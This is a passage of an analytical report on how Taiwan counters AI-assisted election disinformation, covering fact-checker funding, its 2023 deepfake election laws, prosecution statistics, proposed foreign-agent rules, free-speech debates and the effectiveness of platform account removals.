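LINE groups are private, so fact-checkers see only the messages people forward to them. People who already doubt a message are the most likely to report it, since those who believe it have little reason to. In a 2022 survey by the Taiwan FactCheck Center, nearly 60 per cent of respondents had never used a fact-checking service, though 93 per cent thought fake news did serious harm, according to the Taipei Times. In *Taiwan's 2025 misinformation survey*, Sung reported that 96.5 per cent of respondents had encountered false information.

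Language models may also weaken the matching that makes the system fast. Zhao and Naaman's own software, which compared texts character by character, missed about a quarter of the true matches in a test. Such software would probably miss more matches if a model had reworded the rumours, and volunteers would have to find those themselves. Matching by meaning would help, and Cofacts has recently added AI tools, but the software would still have to avoid giving users the answer to a slightly different question.

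Fact-checkers also cannot cover everything, and research cited in *Two Fault Lines* found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones look more accurate. In the February 2026 drill, three groups working together on one subject, with time to prepare, published seven checks on nearly 20 rumours. A military crisis would produce far more rumours.

Political claims get less attention than health scares and scams. Su and Li cite a study of 487 fact-checks the center published over 22 months. Only one directly examined a politician's claim. They blame inexperience and a habit of deference left over from Taiwan's authoritarian past. The center has since become bolder. In 2025 it examined a budget dispute and found that politicians on all sides were choosing figures that suited them. Fact-checks are still little use against the AI clips that only mock politicians.

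### Who pays the fact-checkers

The center takes private money to avoid conflicts of interest with the government, but this has made it dependent on two American companies. Meta provided nearly half of its revenue and Google more than 30 per cent, the Taipei Times reported in December 2025, citing Nikkei Asia. Meta had announced in January 2025 that it would stop working with fact-checkers in the United States, and Eve Chiu warned that the center's own contract could expire in January 2026. She said losing the funding would put the center in "a critical situation". The center was still publishing in 2026 and had been looking for Taiwanese companies to replace the money.

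Depending on platforms also limits what the groups can learn. Chen notes that fact-checkers in Meta's programme cannot see what effect their work has on Facebook. Meta itself could compare how people behave after they see a label.

Cofacts avoids taking money from these companies and runs on small donations, occasional grants and unpaid work. That protects its independence, but a project with a dozen active volunteers could lose much of its capacity if a few of them got tired or changed jobs.

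American government funding was no more secure. In May 2025, after President Trump ordered the agency that funded it dismantled, Radio Free Asia announced that it would lay off about 90 per cent of its staff and close its Asia Fact Check Lab, according to Northwest Asian Weekly's *Radio Free Asia announces mass layoffs amid funding cuts* (2025). The broadcaster's fact-checkers had examined the forged paternity test that circulated before the 2024 vote. That October, the broadcaster wrote in *After 29 years, RFA is on pause* (2025) that losing the lab and its Mandarin services had "severely diminished" independent reporting and fact-checking in Mandarin. Radio Free Asia was publishing in Chinese again by the 2026 campaign.

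Tom Wilson, a governance specialist in Taipei, argued in the Taipei Times in June 2026 that Taiwan's groups could not expand enough without substantial government support. Doublethink Lab hired temporary fact-checkers for the 2024 election, but Wilson doubts that a scattered network of small organisations can keep doing this as campaigns become continuous. He points to France, which has a dedicated agency to counter foreign interference, and wants Taiwan to invest more in prevention.

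State money would solve the groups' most urgent problem, but fact-checkers paid by a DPP government would find it harder to convince KMT voters that they were neutral. Those voters are among the people they most need to reach. A fund with multi-year grants and a board that included both parties would reduce this risk, but the parties would first have to agree to create it.

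## Laws, prosecutions and account removals

Courts and platforms have powers between them that fact-checkers lack, to delete a forged video and to make people say who paid for it. In June 2023 Taiwan's legislature made election deepfakes a specific crime and gave platforms a deadline for removing them. Google, Meta and OpenAI also close accounts under their own rules. So far the police have mostly found suspects inside Taiwan. The companies have removed accounts run by operators in China, but the removals have not stopped those operators for long.

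### What counts as a deepfake

The Interior Ministry sent its proposals to the Cabinet in December 2022, according to the Taipei Times. The resulting amendments put the same rules into the Presidential and Vice Presidential Election and Recall Act, which applied to the January 2024 vote, and the Public Officials Election and Recall Act, which applied to the 2026 local elections.

Both acts define a deepfake as material made by computer synthesis or other technical means that falsely shows a person's words or actions and is convincing enough for others to believe. The definition does not require AI, so the 2023 video in which a forger cut the word "not" from Lai Ching-te's speech would probably qualify even if the forger used only ordinary editing software. Real footage with a false caption probably would not qualify.

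The definition covers only believable material, so it excludes most mockery. The video showing Puma Shen taking drugs easily meets it, but the one showing Lai in a McDonald's uniform probably does not. Much of the 2026 material resembled the Lai video.

### How a candidate gets one removed

The procedure has four steps:

1. The candidate fills in a form, pays a fee and asks the police to examine the recording. Prospective candidates, politicians facing a recall vote and the leaders of recall petitions can also apply. The period runs from the official notice of the election, or the start of a recall, to the day before the vote.
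2. If the police find a deepfake, the candidate sends their findings to the broadcaster or platform with a written request, and copies in the election commission.
3. The broadcaster or platform has two days from receiving the request to stop showing the material, restrict access to it or take it down.
4. It must also keep the recording, the details of anyone who paid to publish it and the usage records for six months, or longer if there is a lawsuit.

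A platform that ignores the request faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about US$6,300 to US$317,000), and further fines if it still does nothing. Even the largest fine is small for a company like Meta.

The two days start only after the police have finished, and the acts set no deadline for the police, which is a serious weakness in the last week of a campaign. The rules on who may apply, and when, also leave gaps. Spamouflage posted the forged endorsement by Terry Gou on polling day in 2024, when the application period had ended and Gou was no longer a candidate. Tsai Ing-wen, one of the main targets in 2026, was not running for office.

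Nobody had reported an election deepfake through this mechanism by October 2026, probably because a quicker route exists. When Shen's voice was cloned, the digital ministry contacted Meta directly and the clip was gone in 73 minutes. A candidate who can get such help has little reason to pay for a police report first. The formal route's one advantage is that it obliges the platform to preserve evidence, which an informal removal probably does not.

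### The criminal penalties

The same amendments added a heavier penalty to an existing offence, spreading falsehoods to influence an election.

| Offence | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|
| Spreading a harmful falsehood to help or hurt a candidate, or to sway a recall vote | 5 years |
| Doing so with a deepfake of a candidate or a party to the recall | 7 years |
| Committing either offence for profit | Up to half as long again, plus a possible fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million |

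Someone who sold deepfakes of a candidate could therefore face ten and a half years in prison. That might deter a Taiwanese video editor, but the managers of a content farm in Hebei run little risk of serving such a sentence unless they travel outside China.

Prosecutors can use the five-year election offence against machine-written text. The Supreme Prosecutors Office's *AI生成或深度偽造（Deepfake）影音、圖片、文字妨害選舉公正性案例研究* (2023) starts from a fake photograph of a Pentagon explosion, which briefly moved American share prices in May 2023. It lists the charges that similar material could bring in Taiwan, including the election offence, frightening the public and manipulating the stock market.

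All of these charges require a falsehood or a threat. Posts from a thousand fake voters saying they are disappointed with the DPP and will not vote may not break any of these rules, because each post expresses an opinion and only its author is invented. Astroturfing of this kind, which Taiwan's monitors considered the larger problem in 2024, is therefore the hardest to prosecute.

### Cases and outcomes

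By mid-November 2026 the police had referred 145 of their 251 cases of election disinformation. Chew reports that smears against candidates and their associates were the most common type, and that the number of cases rose quickly in October and November. The figures cover all election disinformation, with or without AI, and do not show how many suspects prosecutors charged or courts convicted. Cases from the last weeks of the campaign are very unlikely to have reached a verdict by early December.

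The forged recording of Ko Wen-je also shows how slow this work is. Finding that a voice is synthetic does not identify who made it, and the Investigation Bureau was still investigating when it announced its finding on the recording in August 2023.

All 193 suspects in the referred cases are Taiwanese, but the police figures probably understate foreign involvement because operators abroad are usually missing from them.

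### Centres for the 2026 vote

On 3 June 2026 the acting prosecutor general, Hsu Hsi-hsiang, ordered every district prosecutors' office to open a centre for major disinformation cases. The Taipei office took the cases of national importance. According to the Central News Agency's *Taiwan to Set Up Deepfake Response Centers for Year-End Local Elections* (2026), the centres can issue public corrections, notify platforms and ask the police to have a website's domain name disabled. Disabling a domain name is useful against a site that publishes forged columns, but it can't remove a single video from YouTube without blocking the whole site.

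Prosecutors still expected candidates to start the deepfake procedure themselves and pay for it. The digital ministry separately planned to launch a reporting network in August. Jao criticises these measures for concentrating on fake content and neglecting how accounts work together to spread it. The criticism is fair, although platforms can find coordinated accounts much better than prosecutors can, since only platforms can see the login records.

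### The Anti-Infiltration Act

The legislature passed Taiwan's main law against covert Chinese influence, the Anti-Infiltration Act, on 31 December 2019, before the deepfake rules. Anyone who campaigns, lobbies or makes political donations on the instructions of a hostile foreign force, or with its money, can go to prison for up to five years. The act does not require the content to be false, so in principle it could apply to a Taiwanese influencer paid to repeat Beijing's opinions.

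Few of these cases end in a conviction. The Taipei Times reported in January 2026 that prosecutors had indicted 127 people in six years and courts had convicted five, or about 4 per cent, with average sentences of three to six months. Some of the others may still have been awaiting a verdict. Su Chiao-hui, a DPP legislator, said that 80 per cent of the cases investigated since 2023 had not led to a prosecution.

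Liang Wen-chieh, deputy head of the Mainland Affairs Council, which handles Taiwan's policy towards China, denied that the act was useless. He said that prosecutors have to link a specific action to a specific instruction from abroad, and that courts often acquit for lack of evidence, which does not always mean the defendant is innocent. Bonnie Yushih Liao, an international relations scholar at Tamkang University, accepted in the Taipei Times that foreign direction is hard to prove, but warned that officials who talk about acquitted people in this way blur the line between suspicion and judgment.

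DPP legislators wanted to extend the act to cover people who had not yet registered as candidates and to set a minimum sentence of one year, at least twice the average sentence so far. Government ministries raised doubts. The Justice Ministry said there was no objective way to tell whether someone intended to run, so the change might conflict with the principle that criminal law must be clear. The deepfake rules already use the term "prospective candidate", but there it gives people a right to ask for help, and an unclear term does more harm when it decides who goes to prison. Neither change would solve the evidence problem that Liang described.

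### The platform bill that never reached the legislature

In 2022 the National Communications Commission, Taiwan's media regulator, drafted a broader law for online platforms, the Digital Intermediary Services Act. It borrowed from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to public debate. The most disputed clauses would have let government agencies ask a court to restrict unlawful content and, while the court was deciding, have platforms attach a warning to the post. The bill never reached the legislature because of free-speech objections.

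The critics had a good point about the warnings, since an agency under a party's control could have marked a post as false before any judge reviewed it. But when the bill failed, Taiwan also lost a less controversial proposal to make platforms explain how they handle manipulation. Jao points to an American proposal that would open platform data to independent researchers. Such a law would not require officials to decide what is true, and it would help settle the arguments about how many people the fake accounts reached.

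### Rules for advertisers

The 2023 amendments impose some duties on platforms that sell political advertising. Campaign advertisements must name whoever paid for them. Platforms and other media must refuse them from clients in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or foreign countries. Anyone who places an advertisement for somebody else must supply a signed declaration that the real client is eligible. The platform must keep the advertisement, the audience settings and the declaration for four years.

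A dishonest client can sign falsely, and the network that Meta reported in March 2026 was already posing as an ordinary advertiser. The rules also cover only campaign and recall advertisements. They do not cover the posts about pets and travel that the political pages in Watchout's study paid to promote, however those pages use the audience later.

### Amendments under study

On 3 December 2026, five days after the local elections, Cabinet spokeswoman Li Hui-chih said ministries were considering changes to the Public Officials Election and Recall Act and the Anti-Infiltration Act. According to Radio Free Asia, the changes would cover people who harass or threaten others on the instructions of a foreign force or with its money. They would also cover people who actively cooperate with a foreign force, so prosecutors might not have to prove that it gave an order.

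The Cabinet already had a draft from the Justice Ministry. The justice minister, Cheng Ming-chien, told legislators on 18 November that the draft defined transnational repression as cross-border harassment or attacks meant to make people censor themselves, yam News reports. Local helpers, such as private detectives who follow a target, would face heavier sentences. Prosecutors have had to rely on ordinary laws against threats, assault and misuse of personal data, and Cheng said the stalking law could not deal with these cases.

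The Cabinet also supports studying a register of foreign agents, which civil groups called for in October. Anyone who acts for a foreign principal in politics would have to declare it. The government has not yet decided who would register or for which activities.

If a public relations firm in Taipei takes money from a Chinese media group to run political pages, prosecutors using the Anti-Infiltration Act must show that the firm campaigned or lobbied because of the payment. If Taiwan had a register for such work, they would need to show only that the firm did political work for the group without declaring it. They would still have to find the payment, and operators in China would never register. The main benefit would be that Taiwanese firms and influencers who want to stay within the law would have to tell their audiences who pays them.

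Liao recommends this approach and cites Australia, which combined tougher criminal laws with a public register after a wave of Chinese interference in 2017 and 2018. She thinks Taiwan is copying the criminal penalties but not the public disclosure. A badly drafted register can do harm. Russia has used one to brand independent journalists and charities as foreign agents, and in Taiwan a broad definition of who must register could include a temple association or a university that receives mainland visitors.

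Earlier attempts failed. A bill with 31 cosponsors apparently stopped in the legislature's Procedure Committee in March 2021, and one cosponsor told the Taipei Times that the KMT was to blame. Two years later, a speaker quoted by the same newspaper blamed both the KMT and the TPP, but also accused the DPP, which then had a majority, of ignoring the issue because it needed the support of Taiwanese businesspeople in China.

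### Free speech and party politics

The strongest free-speech objections concern proposals that punish opinions. In December 2025 the Cabinet proposed fines of up to NT$1 million for publicly advocating that a foreign power take Taiwan by force, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes fining those calling for nonpeaceful takeover of Taiwan* (2025). Eight days later the Cabinet approved penalties for spreading narratives linked to hostile foreign forces in parks, stations and other public places (Focus Taiwan, 2025). Someone who argues for unification under their own name is not deceiving anyone, so the harm done by fake accounts cannot justify punishing that person. A draft reported by the Taipei Times in January 2026 would also allow up to two years in prison for insulting someone online or with a deepfake, which could cover the kind of satire that the election law does not prohibit.

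Taiwan's courts have long allowed criminal penalties for speech. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a think tank, notes that constitutional interpretations accept punishment for defamation, and that false campaign speech was a crime well before the deepfake amendments. The legislature also raised fines and prison terms in a package of disinformation laws in 2019 and 2020. Critics fear that legislators will keep adding offences in response to new threats without removing old ones.

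The government's best answer is Cheng's argument that transnational repression also harms freedom of expression. That is a strong argument for punishing threats and stalking, but a much weaker one for fining people for their stated opinions. TVBS reported that when opponents attacked the security amendments, Li replied that the target was China's united front work and that all parties should be able to support them. That reply does not address a KMT supporter's worry about who will decide what counts as united front work.

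Cheng said the law could not name China and that officials would judge each case, though he added that the current cases all pointed to "that place". Not naming a country is normal in legal drafting, but it gives prosecutors wide discretion, which matters more in a society where political parties already accuse each other of serving Beijing.

Opposition politicians also suspect the DPP of being more interested in using the issue politically than in passing the laws. Chen Gau-tzu, a TPP legislator, pointed out on 5 November that only two DPP members had signed up to question officials at a committee session on repression. She said DPP chairs had let amendments to the National Security Act stall for half a year and those to the Anti-Infiltration Act for almost ten months, and that the subject was most useful before an election. Liang replied that his council was not in charge of either law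 and that the Cabinet had not finished its own draft when the committee reviewed the Anti-Infiltration Act, Newtalk reports.

Her criticism is hard to dismiss, since the Justice Ministry's draft reached the Cabinet only in the last weeks of the campaign. But Shen has made the same complaint against the KMT and TPP, which together have controlled the legislature since 2024. Both sides could have moved faster. Whether the proposals were timed for the election also has little bearing on whether they are sound.

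### How early the removals come

Platforms can close an account without proving a crime or identifying the operator. They can act on false identities and coordinated behaviour, and both Meta and OpenAI have reported that this works better than judging individual posts. It also raises fewer free-speech problems, because someone who runs fifty accounts under false names loses them regardless of what they posted.

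The audience that a campaign had gained by the time anyone stopped or exposed it varies enormously.

| Accounts | Age | Audience by then |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube channels promoting the "Secret History", January 2024 | About a week | Almost no real viewers, according to Google |
| Chinese police accounts attacking Japan's prime minister, 2025 | Days, for almost 200 of them | Four views for the most popular YouTube video OpenAI found |
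| Nearly 2,700 Threads accounts, November 2026 | Under four months, in almost all cases | Mostly no followers, according to Meta |
| "Noxparable" accounts, exposed in November 2026 | Up to about eighteen months | Tens of millions of views |

Platforms are evidently good at catching accounts that operators create in batches and use immediately. These accounts would probably have attracted few viewers anyway, so their small audiences do not prove that removing them protected anyone. Operators who wait before turning their accounts political do better. Chen Fang-yu of Soochow University has noticed hobby pages that appear about six months before an election and become political as it approaches.

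Steady removals can eliminate most of a network's accounts while its operator waits. As a hypothetical example, if a platform closed 5 per cent of the accounts each week, about 26 of every 100 would survive for six months. If it closed 10 per cent, only six or seven would. The operator can start with more accounts, but each one needs months of plausible posts.

The reported Threads accounts may have been worthless, or personas that still needed a few months of preparation. A guess in the government's internal report was that operators in "China or Russia" had created them, a vague attribution for what officials presented as a Chinese campaign. The 260 or so accounts behind the AI videos on the government's list were much more important, averaging about 9,000 interactions each. AsiaOne reports that officials also told Meta about these accounts and that some of the accounts they had flagged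 were gone, but not how many of the 260 were among them.

Through this informal channel, officials choose the accounts and Meta decides whether to remove them. Neither has published the list, so outsiders cannot check whether any of the accounts belonged to a real critic of the government. The deepfake procedure is slower, but it produces a police finding that a court can review.

### Whether the operators return

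Spamouflage returned to YouTube with the forged Gou recording about three days after the platform suspended the "Secret History" channels. Google disrupted more than 10,000 instances of the network's activity in the first quarter of 2024, after years of removals. The operators evidently treated losing accounts as routine.

The best evidence that account removals hurt the operators comes from the complaints of GoLaxy's engineers and the losses that the Chinese police user recorded. Replacing accounts takes money and staff time, and a network that keeps starting again never builds up followers. Nobody has shown whether the operators of the network Meta reported in March 2026 came back under other names.

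Bans by AI companies have a different effect, because the operator loses a tool but keeps the fake accounts. The Chinese police unit apparently went ahead with its campaign against Sanae Takaichi without ChatGPT, and it had reportedly already tried open Chinese models, which no outside company can switch off. OpenAI's later ban of the user did little to limit what the unit could write. The ban's main value was the evidence OpenAI published from the user's chats, which would have stayed hidden if the unit had run an open model inside the police bureau.
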